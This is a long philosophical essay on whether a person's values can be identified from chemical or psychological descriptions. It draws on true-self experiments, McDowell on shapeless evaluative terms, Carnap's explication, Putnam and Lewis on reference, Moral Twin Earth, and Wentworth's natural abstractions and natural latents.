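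A different response is that some vocabularies suit the world better than others. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis proposes that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same concepts. Steiner objected that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that they aren't all equally natural, because efficient learners favour some concepts much more strongly than others. This may well rule out "grue", but it is less clear that it rules out "orgal", since the difference between a patient's own kidney and a machine is very useful to a transplant surgeon. If "healthy" and "orgal" are both natural enough, somebody still has to find out which one the woman cares about.

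### Accurate about what she does, faithful to what she values

A description of a person can succeed in two ways that are easily confused. It can be accurate about her behaviour, or it can be faithful to how people talk about values, meaning that it attributes to her the values that competent speakers would if they knew what she does, says, defends and regrets.

Moving to a lower level of description generally improves accuracy. Dennett accepts that predictions from the physical stance are more accurate than those from the design stance, which are more accurate than those from the intentional stance, although the calculations are usually too demanding to carry out. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to discover a pattern so superior that people will stop talking about beliefs altogether. Dennett regards this as a hunch. If Churchland turned out to be right, people would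 have a better way to predict one another, but it is unclear whether the new theory would distinguish what somebody values from what she merely does.

A lower-level description can predict a person's behaviour more accurately without being more faithful to her values. The biochemical model could correctly predict whether she eats a biscuit 99 times in 100 and still contain nothing that corresponds to the resolution she made on Monday. "She values her health" will be wrong on many afternoons when she is tired, but her friends will go on saying it. They regard some of those afternoons as lapses, whereas all of them count as errors when the description is scored for accuracy.

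Talk about values is behaviour too, so a sufficiently accurate model would predict that the woman will say "I value my health", along with everything her friends will say about her. To infer her values from these sentences, an observer would still have to add a rule about which ones to believe, and when. If the model already predicted all the talk and all the eating, that rule would make the description longer without correcting any errors, so a method that looked for the shortest description would leave it out.

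Facts from lower levels can still make a description more accurate, as the retired teacher's wife found when she learned about his tablets. But people who know all the same facts may disagree about whether he values gambling, and the extent of their agreement limits how closely any description can match the way people talk about values.

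## What everyday value talk requires

One participant in the 2019 discussion was very confident that simple chemical generalisations would fit value talk badly. Whether that is right depends on what people use value talk for, and prediction is only one use. Suppose a friend remarks that the woman values her health. He may be predicting that she will keep Thursday's dentist appointment, or explaining why she gets off the bus two stops early. If he says it while she is eating a biscuit, he may be excusing her by implying that the biscuit is out of character. If she has had a cough for a month and hasn't seen a doctor, he may say it to her as advice. And if she says it of herself, she makes a commitment, so her friends can fairly complain when she ignores the cough for a year.

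A chemical rule could replace everyday value talk for predicting behavior if it were accurate enough, and perhaps for some explanations. It is harder to see how it could replace value talk in its other uses, such as making commitments. For example, a woman who reports that biscuits raise her dopamine has not committed herself to eating or avoiding them.

Whether people excuse an action also depends on their own moral attitudes. Cullen found in *When do circumstances excuse?* that these attitudes often predict which explanation of an action people prefer far better than their beliefs about how much the action depended on circumstances. When the action was a sexual encounter between two men, highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to blame something outside the men's characters, such as stress one of them had endured.

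Advice to be true to yourself may not need to describe anything. People who feel authentic also tend to report greater well-being. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) suggest that this is because most people believe a "true self" should guide their behaviour, and treat feeling authentic as a sign that they are living well. This explanation could hold even if nobody had a true self at any level of description.

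### Experiments on the true self

People usually use "true self" to mean who someone really is, deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of how observers decide what belongs to it. In Study 1, 130 people read about changes in someone who was unlike them in almost every way. Four changes were for the better, such as a neglectful father reforming, four were for the worse, and four were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self", made up of things learned from society or other people. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones.

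The researchers had decided which changes were good, so in Study 2 they compared how 201 liberals and conservatives judged changes in a person. Some changes were in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion, and others were in a liberal direction, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Each group was more inclined to see a true self emerging when the person moved towards that group's views.

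Study 3 was about inner conflict. Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, had written about Mark Pierpont, a real man who was attracted to men and disapproved of the attraction, as his church had taught him to. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Knobe reports that the public tends to find Pierpont's true self in his sexual urges, whereas most philosophers would look to his considered commitments. In the study, some participants read about a man who strongly desired other men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong, and others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. All participants then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

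Liberals tended to say that the tolerant belief belonged to the man's true self and the disapproving belief did not, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have said that both men's beliefs belonged to it, and if they identified it with urges, they would have said that neither did.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. Lee and Feldman left out the third because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. For the political changes, participants rated how much they agreed that a true self had emerged, on a nine-point scale.

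| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The political effect was much stronger than in 2014, rising from 0.04 to 0.35 on a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1. The difference between good and bad changes fell from 0.39 to 0.20. The new study allowed people to call themselves independents, which probably made the two political groups more distinct, and American politics may also have become more polarized between the studies.

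Moral approval influences these judgements but doesn't determine them. Participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self. In the story about a boss, 59 per cent attributed his change for the worse to his true self, while only 44 per cent did so for his change for the better. Someone who knew only what a participant approved of would often guess that participant's judgement wrongly.

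*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 2018) tested groups that might not share the pattern. These were misanthropes and people from three cultures that psychologists class as interdependent, where people are supposed to think of themselves mainly through their relations with others. The belief in a good true self appeared in all of these groups. A contributor to the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* complained that many anthropologists, if not most, find the contrast between interdependent and independent cultures too vague to be worth discussing. The contributor added that showing morality to be central to the self in many places is only indirect evidence that people everywhere distinguish a true self from the rest of the self. *Nina Strohminger's response* conceded that nobody had established universality and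 defended the more modest claim that the pattern is robust across cultures.

### Does the judge's morality affect what a person "values"?

People may talk about a true self more loosely than they talk about values, so the result needs testing with the word "values" itself. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports such a test with 54 undergraduates, using stories from an earlier study by Knobe and Erica Roedder. In one story, a man believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, acts on it, and wishes he could stop. In the other, the man, like Huckleberry Finn, believes he ought to favour his own race but sometimes feels and acts on a pull towards equality that he wishes he could lose.

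Participants rated whether the man valued what he was drawn to "despite his conscious beliefs", on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The average was 4.41 when he was drawn to equality and 6.63 when he was drawn to discrimination. Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts of valuing imply that he values neither, because in both stories he rejects the pull on reflection. Participants gave almost the same ratings in the two stories for how far his beliefs and feelings drew him towards the act. Their ratings of whether his true self drew him towards it differed between the stories, and statistically this difference accounted for part of the difference in what they thought he valued.

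A further experiment with 570 people provides weaker support for that explanation. Before reading a story, participants learned that the man in it was fundamentally good or fundamentally evil "deep down in his very essence". If the explanation is right, those told he was evil should have been more willing to say that he valued the discrimination he was drawn to. They were, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only about 140 participants read this story, too few to distinguish so small a difference from chance. The same description had a much larger effect on whether people called a contented wrongdoer happy. So there is decent evidence that moral judgements affect what people say somebody values, but it is less clear that beliefs about a true self are the reason.

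Some psychologists trace the belief in a good true self to a general habit of explaining things by hidden essences. Lee and Feldman cited a 2019 paper in support of this, but one of its authors, reviewing their work, objected that the paper's studies had not asked about the morality of the true self (*Reply to decision letter #372*, Peer Community in Registered Reports). Another possibility is that people attribute an attitude more readily when they think its object merits it. Prinzing, Earp and Knobe compared this idea with the true-self explanation in six studies, but these concerned emotions such as happiness.

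Kauppinen (2006) offers a third explanation in *Lovers of the Good*, a comment on the original experiments. He accepts that people are more likely to say that somebody values a thing if they value it themselves, but he denies that its goodness is part of what makes the statement true. In one of the stories he discusses, a man feels guilty about favouring his own race, although he believes he ought to favour it. Kauppinen finds this puzzling, because people normally feel guilty about failing to do what they believe they ought to do. He thinks readers resolve the puzzle with the principle of charity, which Lewis used to interpret Karl. They suppose that the man has met people of other races and seen that they matter, even if he can't put this into words. These extra psychological facts would make it true that he values equality, and readers use their own morality only as a clue to what he is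 probably like.

Kauppinen defends the clue as fairly good, since nearly anyone we meet knows that it is wrong to kick a man who is on the ground. He also thinks strong evidence can override it. People readily say that Hitler had abhorrent values, because nothing in his conduct suggests otherwise.

The undergraduates' nearly equal ratings of the man's beliefs and feelings count a little against Kauppinen. If readers were inventing extra psychology for him, it might be expected to appear in those ratings. But two short questions could easily miss an imagined history of friendships, and the extra psychology may have appeared in the answers about his true self.

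### A feature or a bias

A liberal and a conservative could read the same complete description of the man who desires other men and disapproves of that desire, and still disagree about what he values because they disagree about sexual ethics. If they do, no rule that takes only his description as input can reproduce both verdicts, whether the description is chemical or psychological. To predict both verdicts, an observer also has to describe the judges.

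The experiments are a problem for anyone who hopes to find a person's true values by matching value talk, because in cases of inner conflict the talk depends partly on who is talking. In Lee and Feldman's study, liberals and conservatives differed about the conservative changes by an average of 1.74 points on a nine-point scale, which is a large gap but still leaves a good deal of agreement. The experiments don't favour psychology over chemistry as such.

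In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues that moral considerations are part of the basic competence people use to make sense of one another. On his view, a speaker who set them aside would not be using the ordinary concept more carefully. In *There is no such thing as the true self*, Jarrett (2017) says the same research shows that people's ideas of what is good skew their views of the true self, although he thinks the concept is useful.

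One way to decide between these descriptions is to ask whether people would withdraw a verdict if they learned what had influenced it. A shopper who learns that the shop's lights made a grey coat look blue will stop calling it blue. The conservative might similarly reconsider when she learns that her politics affected her view of the man. But she might instead reply that his faith is obviously the best thing in him, and that liberals can't see this because they are wrong about sex. She would then be treating the goodness of his belief as relevant to whether it is one of his values. If she is right to do so, nobody can find out what the man values without first settling an argument in sexual ethics. A discovery about morality could then determine whether he values chastity, even if nobody had learned anything new about him, which is hard to accept as an account of what "he values chastity"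 means.

Value talk has different uses, which suggests a less sweeping answer. Whether the man will leave his church doesn't depend on whether he ought to, so a judge who lets her approval shape her forecast is biased, unless approval is good evidence in the way Kauppinen describes. But someone who excuses an act as out of character is partly asking others to go on thinking well of the person who did it, and her view of the act probably plays some part in that. When the retired teacher's wife decided that the gambling wasn't really him, she was probably both predicting his behavior and excusing it. Her husband's neurologist could correct the prediction without addressing the excuse.

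### Terms without a shape

Even a community that agreed about morality might use evaluative words in ways that no chemical description could capture. John McDowell argued for something close to this in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). It can be kind to lend a friend money or to refuse, and to call someone whose mother has just died or to leave him alone for a week. McDowell thought that such acts may have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluative language. Philosophers now call terms like "kind" shapeless for this reason.

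McDowell was arguing against philosophers who divide a word like "kind" into a neutral description and an attitude of approval. If they were right, an outsider who had no idea why anybody cares about kindness could learn the description and apply it to new cases as well as anyone. McDowell doubted this, because to see that leaving the bereaved man alone resembles lending the money, the outsider would need some understanding of why people call things kind. She wouldn't have to share the community's concern, but she would have to be able to imagine having it.

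Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience. Even if two acts that differ in kindness must also differ in some other way, kind acts may seem to have no common pattern when described in physical terms.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that we could never have learned words that applied to a jumble. They discuss "right", but the argument applies equally to "kind". A child hears the word used of a limited number of acts, perhaps a few dozen, and then applies it to new ones much as other people do. If the kind acts had nothing in common descriptively, the examples would have given her no guidance about the next case. It doesn't help to say that what they have in common is kindness. Since no two acts differ in kindness alone, she can only tell the kind ones from the others by some descriptive difference between them. Her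 success therefore shows that there is a descriptive pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. (People can recognise a grammatical sentence in the same way without being able to state the rules of grammar.)

A defender of McDowell can answer that the child relies on more than the examples. Children learn "funny" from a few dozen jokes because the next good joke makes them laugh too. A shared sense of humour groups the jokes together, and a creature without one might never find the pattern in the jokes themselves. Jackson and his colleagues could accept this and say that the pattern is a relation between jokes and people, which a psychologist could describe without finding any of the jokes funny. McDowell would object that people also laugh when they are nervous, and that "funny" applies to what deserves laughter. "Deserves" is itself an evaluative word, and neither side can force the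 other to give up its view of whether such words are dispensable.

Jackson and his colleagues argue only that some descriptive pattern exists, not that it is short or any shorter in the vocabulary of chemistry. Pekka Väyrynen suggests in "Shapelessness in Context" (2014) that evaluative words owe their apparent shapelessness to general features of language that are not specific to evaluation. "Chair", for example, is not an evaluative word, but chairs have no interesting chemistry in common, since people make them from oak, steel, plastic and ice. One can therefore expect simple chemical definitions of "kind" to fail for the same reason, whether or not McDowell is right.

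### From what is valuable to what a person values

McDowell's thesis is about which acts are kind, or more generally about what is valuable, whereas "she values kindness" describes the woman. The thesis applies to some parts of that sentence more than others.

The claim that value terms are shapeless applies most easily to what a person values. Suppose she values kindness. If "kind" is shapeless, meaning that kind acts share no pattern that can be described without the concept of kindness, then a list of the movements, sounds and transfers of money she has welcomed so far won't show an observer which act she will welcome next. The observer needs the concept of kindness to extend the list as she would. But some things she values can be described without such a concept. If she values the survival of a language, a linguist can say fairly neutrally what its survival would consist of. If she wants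 to keep the two kidneys she was born with, an anatomist can fully describe what she values.

The woman's ability to recognise kindness is located in one finite brain, so it seems there must be a pattern in what she calls kind, which a neuroscientist might discover. But that pattern would include her mistakes. If her sister persuades her that her help for an elderly neighbour is patronising, she will probably be dismayed and stop, because she wanted to be kind, not just to do whatever she was disposed to call kind. A record of her dispositions up to that conversation would have misrepresented what she valued. The record could include her disposition to be persuaded, but people can also persuade her of things that are false, so the observer has to decide which changes of mind count as corrections.

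Fear might have a fairly neat basis in the brain, even though the things people fear, such as spiders, examinations and the wrath of God, have no chemistry in common. The same might be true of the attitude of valuing, and McDowell's argument about kindness doesn't rule this out. If so, a neuroscientist could detect that the woman was valuing something, but would still need words like "kind" to say what the woman valued.

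The attitude of valuing may still be shapeless, because identifying it requires distinguishing values from lapses. The woman may eat the biscuit because she is tired, because she has been drinking, or because a charming host has pressed it on her. Each of these is a lapse, if it is one, because she responded less well to her own reasons than she should have. Calling it a lapse therefore judges how well she reasoned, and the conditions that impair reasoning may be as miscellaneous as kind acts. To the extent that "she values her health" depends on discounting lapses, it would be hard to capture in a neutral description of her. If Knobe is right that moral goodness belongs to the ordinary concept of valuing, then "values" is itself partly an evaluative word and McDowell's thesis applies to it directly, whereas on Kauppinen's view it does not.

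### Changing the concept

A scientist could accept all this and still decline to match ordinary usage. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. His example is "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it let them make far more generalizations about the animals it covers. Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that it supports many general laws or theorems) and as simple as the other requirements allow. He did not require close similarity, and he expected considerable differences.

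Several proposals about values look better as explications than as accounts of what people mean. Economists who define "prefers" as "chooses when she could have either" have an exact concept and a large body of theorems about it, but the concept leaves out regret. Someone could likewise stipulate that a person values whatever her reward system treats as a reward. The hungry child would then value a certain level of blood sugar for its own sake. That result is a problem for a theory of what desire is, but it might be acceptable in an explication if the new concept predicted how children learn to eat.

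In a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, P. F. Strawson objected that this procedure often changes the subject, because an exact scientific substitute does not solve a philosophical problem that arises from the concepts people use in ordinary life. He compared the procedure to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that people do some of them better with a special tool, such as the microtome that biologists use to cut very thin slices.

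Both seem right about different people. The teacher's neurologist wants to know which patients will stop gambling when he lowers their dose, and a precise measure of reward might serve him better than the word "values". The teacher's wife wants to know whether her husband still cares about the grandchildren whose savings he lost. If the neurologist gave her that measure, she could fairly say he hadn't answered her question.

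Carnap's procedure also offers limited help to someone who believes in true values, because he held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory for a purpose but that it makes no sense to ask whether it is correct. An economist, a neurologist and a court might each replace "values" with a different exact concept that suits their work. On Carnap's view, a reward-based definition could work better than every alternative in the laboratory without being the single correct account of what the teacher values.

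## Whether the word "values" could name a physical kind

Probably the best objection to the claim that ordinary talk rules chemistry out is that "values" might work like "water". When chemists found that water is H2O, they learned something about the stuff people already called "water", rather than replacing the everyday concept with a more useful one, as Carnap recommended for vague words. If "values" works the same way, neuroscientists might one day discover what it names, and the poor match between simple chemical rules and ordinary talk would matter much less than it seems to.

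### Water and jade

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) explains how such a discovery is possible. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, whose rivers hold a clear, drinkable liquid with a long formula that he shortened to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H2O. Putnam held that the English word "water" referred to H2O even then, so an English traveller who called XYZ "water" would have been wrong. Speakers use the look and taste of water to pick out samples, and they mean the word to cover whatever is of the same kind as those samples. That kind depends on what the samples are actually made of, which speakers may not know.

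Saul Kripke made a similar case about gold in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures he gave in 1970. If people found out that gold only looks yellow because of an optical illusion, it would still be gold. Iron pyrites isn't gold, even though it looks much like it.

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that people were using the word "jade" for two minerals: nephrite, a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Jewellers went on calling both jade. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte says that Chinese carvers, who had worked nephrite for thousands of years, knew that the jadeite arriving from Burma was a different stone and came to accept it as jade anyway. On his account, their earlier use of the word had not settled whether jadeite was jade, so they decided that it was rather than discovering it.

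To test whether "values" names a physical kind, one could look for a single mechanism behind the clear cases of valuing. Schroeder proposed the reward system, but experiments can separate wanting from liking, and neither is the same as endorsing a desire. So far, "values" looks more like "jade", which names two different minerals. A jeweller can call both minerals jade without difficulty, but a person can crave a drug that gives her no pleasure, and anyone who counts both wanting and liking as valuing still has to say whether she values the drug.

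Another test is whether speakers would defer to a scientific discovery. A prospector who learns that her nugget is pyrite stops calling it gold. Suppose a neuroscientist tells Ann, the woman with the biscuit, that her concern for a dying language involves none of the brain activity behind her other values. Ann gives money to the school that teaches the language, argues for it and would grieve if it closed. She would probably conclude that the neuroscientist had not yet found everything that valuing involves, rather than that she had never valued the language. If most speakers agreed with her, "values" would not work like "gold".

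Suppose people on Twin Earth talk, choose and regret as Ann does but have no dopamine. Many readers agree with Putnam that XYZ is not water, but hardly anyone would say that these people value nothing. Someone could still object that they only seem to value things, and multiple realisation alone would not refute this. But the objection is weaker when the dispute is about what a word refers to, because the way people use the word is then direct evidence.

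Valuing may still have a hidden nature. Kripke thought that nobody could identify pain with a brain state the way physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Valuing is more like heat in this respect. Ann can feel sure that she values something and be wrong, so a scientist might be able to correct her.

### Fit and naturalness

Putnam's account of "water" relies on the phrase "same kind", which needs a meaning too. He later turned this difficulty into a general argument. Suppose each object in the world is assigned a different object as its counterpart, no two objects share a counterpart, and Ann's is the Eiffel Tower. Suppose also that every name now refers to the counterpart of what it used to refer to, and every predicate applies to the counterparts of what it used to apply to. "Ann is hungry" is now about the Eiffel Tower, but it is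 true in exactly the same circumstances as before. So an interpretation can make people's sentences true and still get the meanings of their words wrong.

Lewis found the conclusion incredible. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he answered that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidates are. A property is natural to the extent that the things that have it are really similar. Charge and mass are very natural, unlike the property of being either the Eiffel Tower or a hungry person. Most properties are not very natural, because any collection of things, however miscellaneous, shares some property. As Lewis put it, properties carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*).

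As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the resulting theory, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making true the sentences that speakers accept against giving their words natural referents. Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis held this theory himself or only offered it in reply to Putnam. The theory explains well why "water" refers to H2O, since that referent makes nearly everything people say about water true and is far more natural than "whatever is clear and drinkable".

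There are at least three candidates for what Ann values. One is whatever sets off a dopamine signal in her midbrain. Another is whatever she is in a certain psychological state towards, caring about it over time and treating it as a reason. The last is whatever she would prefer if she were informed and rational. Lewis gave no numbers, but invented ones show how the balance works. Let fit be the share of ordinary statements about Ann's values that a candidate makes true, and let naturalness also run from 0 to 1. If *w* is the weight given to naturalness, each candidate scores

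*(1 − w) × fit + w × naturalness*

| Candidate | Fit | Naturalness | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.4 | Score if *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine signal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 | **0.72** |
| Psychological state | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | **0.68** | 0.59 |
| Idealised preference | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.83** | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The idealised preference has the best fit because people often correct themselves about what they value, although the man who would love opera after ten years of lessons might lower its score. It is the least natural because "informed and rational" takes so long to spell out. With these numbers, the idealised preference scores highest when the weight on naturalness is below 0.25, the psychological state when it is between 0.25 and about 0.56, and the dopamine signal when it is higher. Neither Ann nor English speakers have ever considered this weight, so somebody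 who knew every fact about them could still reach any of the three verdicts, depending on the weight used.

One could try to work out *w*, the weight given to naturalness, from words whose reference is already clear. Suppose that, as a referent for "water", H2O scores 0.95 for fit and 0.9 for naturalness, while "whatever is clear and drinkable" scores 1 and 0.3. H2O has the higher total as long as *w* is above about 0.08. Suppose also that, as a referent for "jade", jadeite alone scores 0.5 and 0.9, while the two minerals together score 1 and 0.6. Since "jade" refers to both minerals, *w* has to be below about 0.63. Any of the three candidates for Ann's values can still have the highest total within those limits.

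Other invented numbers would give other limits, but the case of water would probably still be weak evidence that "what Ann values" refers to a dopamine signal. H2O already fit most of what people said about water, so naturalness only had to decide between candidates that fit almost equally well. For "what Ann values" to refer to a dopamine signal, naturalness would have to outweigh a large part of what Ann and her friends say about her.

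### Natural by which measure?

The dopamine signal may not deserve its high score for naturalness. According to *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018), Lewis seems to measure naturalness by how far a property's definition is from the properties of microphysics. A molecule of dopamine has 22 atoms, and a chemist can define it in a line. To define a dopamine signal, she also has to describe nerve cells, their normal rate of firing and whatever makes a burst count as a response to reward. The molecule therefore scores higher than the signal. But the gut and the kidneys also produce dopamine, for purposes unrelated to wanting. If "values" referred to the molecule, Ann would value whatever raised the amount of dopamine anywhere in her body, and even Schroeder would reject that.

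The psychological state does even worse by this measure, because if creatures with a different chemistry can share it, its definition in physical terms may be an endless list of alternatives. The same problem affects "chair" and "river", yet people manage to refer to those, so the measure is probably at fault. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers three repairs, including what he calls macronaturalism, the idea that some large-scale properties are natural in their own right.

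Mark van Roojen (2006) made naturalness relative to a discipline. The properties that are more natural for physics may differ from those that are more natural for biology, and what a speaker's words refer to depends on which discipline she is engaged in. "Values" might then refer to a pattern of reward when the retired teacher's neurologist uses it at work, and to a psychological state when the teacher's wife uses it at home. This gives up the single answer that a believer in true values wants. Laura and François Schroeter raised a deeper problem. Being engaged in a discipline is a matter of what someone is thinking about, and a theory meant to explain how thoughts come to be about things can't take that for granted.

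Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) avoid the difficulty by counting the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural, whoever is speaking. If neuroscience and psychology are both serious sciences, the dopamine signal and the psychological state might both score 1 for naturalness. The psychological state would then score higher overall at any weight on naturalness below 1, because it fits ordinary talk better.

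### Moral Twin Earth

Dunaway and McPherson were trying to answer an argument that moral words do not refer in the way "water" does. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (1992) made it against Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Suppose that consequences regulate the use of "wrong" on Earth, and that duties regulate it on a planet Horgan and Timmons called Moral Twin Earth. Boyd's theory seems to imply that "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets. An Earthling who says that killing one person to save five isn't wrong would then not contradict a Twin Earthling who says that it is. Most people accept this kind of result for H2O and XYZ, but the Earthling and the Twin Earthling seem to disagree.

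One can try the same test on "values" by imagining two towns, one that applies the word to a person's strongest desires and another that applies it to the desires he endorses. Their residents argue about what Frankfurt's unwilling addict values. If they only want to predict whether he will take the drug tonight, the argument should end once they notice that they use the word differently. It probably won't end if they are deciding whether to lock the drug away from him. "Values" therefore seems to resemble "wrong" when people use it to decide how to treat somebody.

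This may show only that the towns disagree about what to do. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) argue that moral disagreement between communities does not depend on shared meaning. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) defends Boyd more directly, arguing that his theory includes an epistemic condition on reference and was never open to the objection. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the philosopher Timothy Williamson points out that two groups' words could pick out different properties, each natural enough, while the groups still disagreed about whose distinction was more natural. Settling that disagreement would not determine which property the two towns should consult about the addict.

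Dunaway and McPherson accept that both peoples mean the same thing by "wrong", and explain this by naturalness. If wrongness is a basic property of moral theory, it is so natural that the word refers to it even when people with badly mistaken moral opinions use it. Williams objects that other properties of actions may be just as natural. He imagines a community of egoists who think an act is wrong if it fails to serve the agent's interests. Self-interest might be a basic property in economics, which would make it as natural as wrongness. It would also fit the egoists' opinions better, so their word would refer to it and their moral theory would be true of what they were talking about.

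Williams calls such properties false friends, and one of his examples is the property of being caused by certain chemical agents. The same objection applies to the word "values". If some neuroscientific properties are perfectly natural, then people who believed that valuing was a dopamine signal would refer to that signal when they used the word, and nobody could correctly tell them that they had misunderstood valuing.

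### Making sense of the speaker

Williams's own theory, which develops Lewis's principle of charity, holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her beliefs and actions most responsive to good reasons. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Kant was right and that an act is wrong when it violates the categorical imperative. In his example, Sally is a utilitarian who thinks an act is wrong when it fails to maximise pleasure. She judges that Harry's cheating was wrong and blames him for it.

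If Sally's word referred to failing to maximise pleasure, her theory would be true, but she would be blaming Harry for something that is not in itself a good reason for blame. Interpreting the word as wrongness makes her theory false but her blame reasonable. A narrower property, such as selfish deception, would not make sense of her decision not to blame Harry for voting tactically. She withholds blame because she judges that it wasn't wrong, but an act that involves no selfish deception might still deserve blame on other grounds.

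Naturalness has a smaller role in this theory. Someone who has seen 500 green emeralds arguably has reason to expect the next one to be green, and no reason to expect it to be grue, so an interpreter should take her to be thinking about green. But this argument applies only to concepts that people use to generalise from past cases to new ones.

People use the word "values" to predict what a friend will do, but they also treat the fact that she values something as a reason to help her get it. In the retired teacher's case, a state of his reward system might be the best basis for predicting his gambling without giving his wife any reason to hand him the car keys. Williams describes a speaker called Suzy whose concept of wrongness has two basic uses, and no single interpretation can make both reasonable. He concludes that her concept does not determinately refer to wrongness. The word "values"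 may sometimes fail to refer determinately for the same reason.

His method also needs premises about which reactions are reasonable, and he accepts that people can dispute them. So no one can use it to discover what "values" names without first taking a view about reasons.

### Wentworth's robot

Wentworth answered Steiner with the example of a robot whose engineer wrote in its goals as a utility function. He agreed that a physical system can seem to want different things at different levels, but thought that "human values" could still have a unique referent, because the phrase belongs to a speaker's model of the world, and that model already specifies the level at which to look. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a chemical description casts doubt on the psychological one. When Ann's sister says that Ann values her health, she isn't talking about molecules, just as the engineer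 isn't talking about voltages when describing the robot's goals.

Steiner had anticipated part of this. He said that an agent whose values were written into it could refer to them as the things specified there, but that human beings have to pick out their values by how those values affect behaviour, which depends on how they divide the world into categories.

Suppose instead that two engineers each write a function for the robot, one favouring speed and the other safety, and a third part of the code switches between them according to battery charge. "The function they built in" no longer refers to one thing, although everybody agrees that the goals are in the software and not in the circuits. Ann's wish for sugar and her concern for her health look more like these two functions than like the single function in Wentworth's original robot.

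Wentworth suggested representing a person's values as several rankings held by different parts of her. He doesn't think she needs a single ranking of everything. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he gave a related example. Traders who together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google might end up with 150 of each through different sequences of trades. After one sequence they might swap the shares one for one, and after another two for one, because the trades left different people rich. Nobody can exploit such a market for free money, but no utility function describes it. If Ann is at all like the market, "her values" could refer to the whole arrangement, but the arrangement would not always determine which of two things she values more.

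### Natural abstractions

Wentworth also hopes to show that the concepts in a speaker's model are not arbitrary. In the AXRP interview he discussed *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Molecules on its surface detect whether the sugar concentration is rising. If it is, the bacterium keeps going, and if not, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about its goals and decisions, but they model it as a system of chemical reactions. Wentworth said nobody knew how to recover the goals from the reactions. He expected that mathematics could eventually capture the biologists' intuition.

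A method that did this would greatly strengthen the comparison with water, because it would connect descriptions of goals to chemistry without relying on anyone's judgement. It would still have to identify the goal. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest, so one could describe it as seeking food or as seeking whatever triggers its sensors, much as with the thermostat.

Wentworth and David Lorell have since made the idea of a natural abstraction more exact, with what they call natural latents. Take several separate observations of some system. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

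- **Mediation:** once an observer knows the variable, none of the observations tells her anything more about the others.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the variable from any one of the observations alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example of a physical kind. It accounts for what two distant regions of the gas have in common, and a thermometer in either region is enough to measure it.

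Suppose one observer describes the gas with a natural latent *A*, and another describes the same two regions with a natural latent *B*. Either region alone reveals *B* (redundancy), and the regions are independent once *A* is known (mediation). Independent regions can be certain to reveal the same value of *B* only if *B* has just one possible value once *A* is known, so *A* must determine *B*. The same argument shows that *B* determines *A*, so each observer can translate the other's description, though they may use different words.

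Ann's concern for her health could be a similar natural latent. It would explain why her shopping, her conversations with her sister and her visits to the dentist are correlated, and a perceptive observer might infer it from any of them. A single burst of dopamine on Tuesday would fail the redundancy condition, because nobody could infer it from what Ann told her sister on Sunday.

But Ann's genome nearly meets both conditions for the DNA in her cells, because it can be read from almost any cell and it accounts for what the cells share. Natural latents can therefore exist at several levels, and which ones observers find depends on what they observe. The proof shows that observers will agree if they start from the same observations. It doesn't show that they should start from Ann's conversations and choices instead of her cells, although anyone interested in talk about values has an obvious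 reason to do so.

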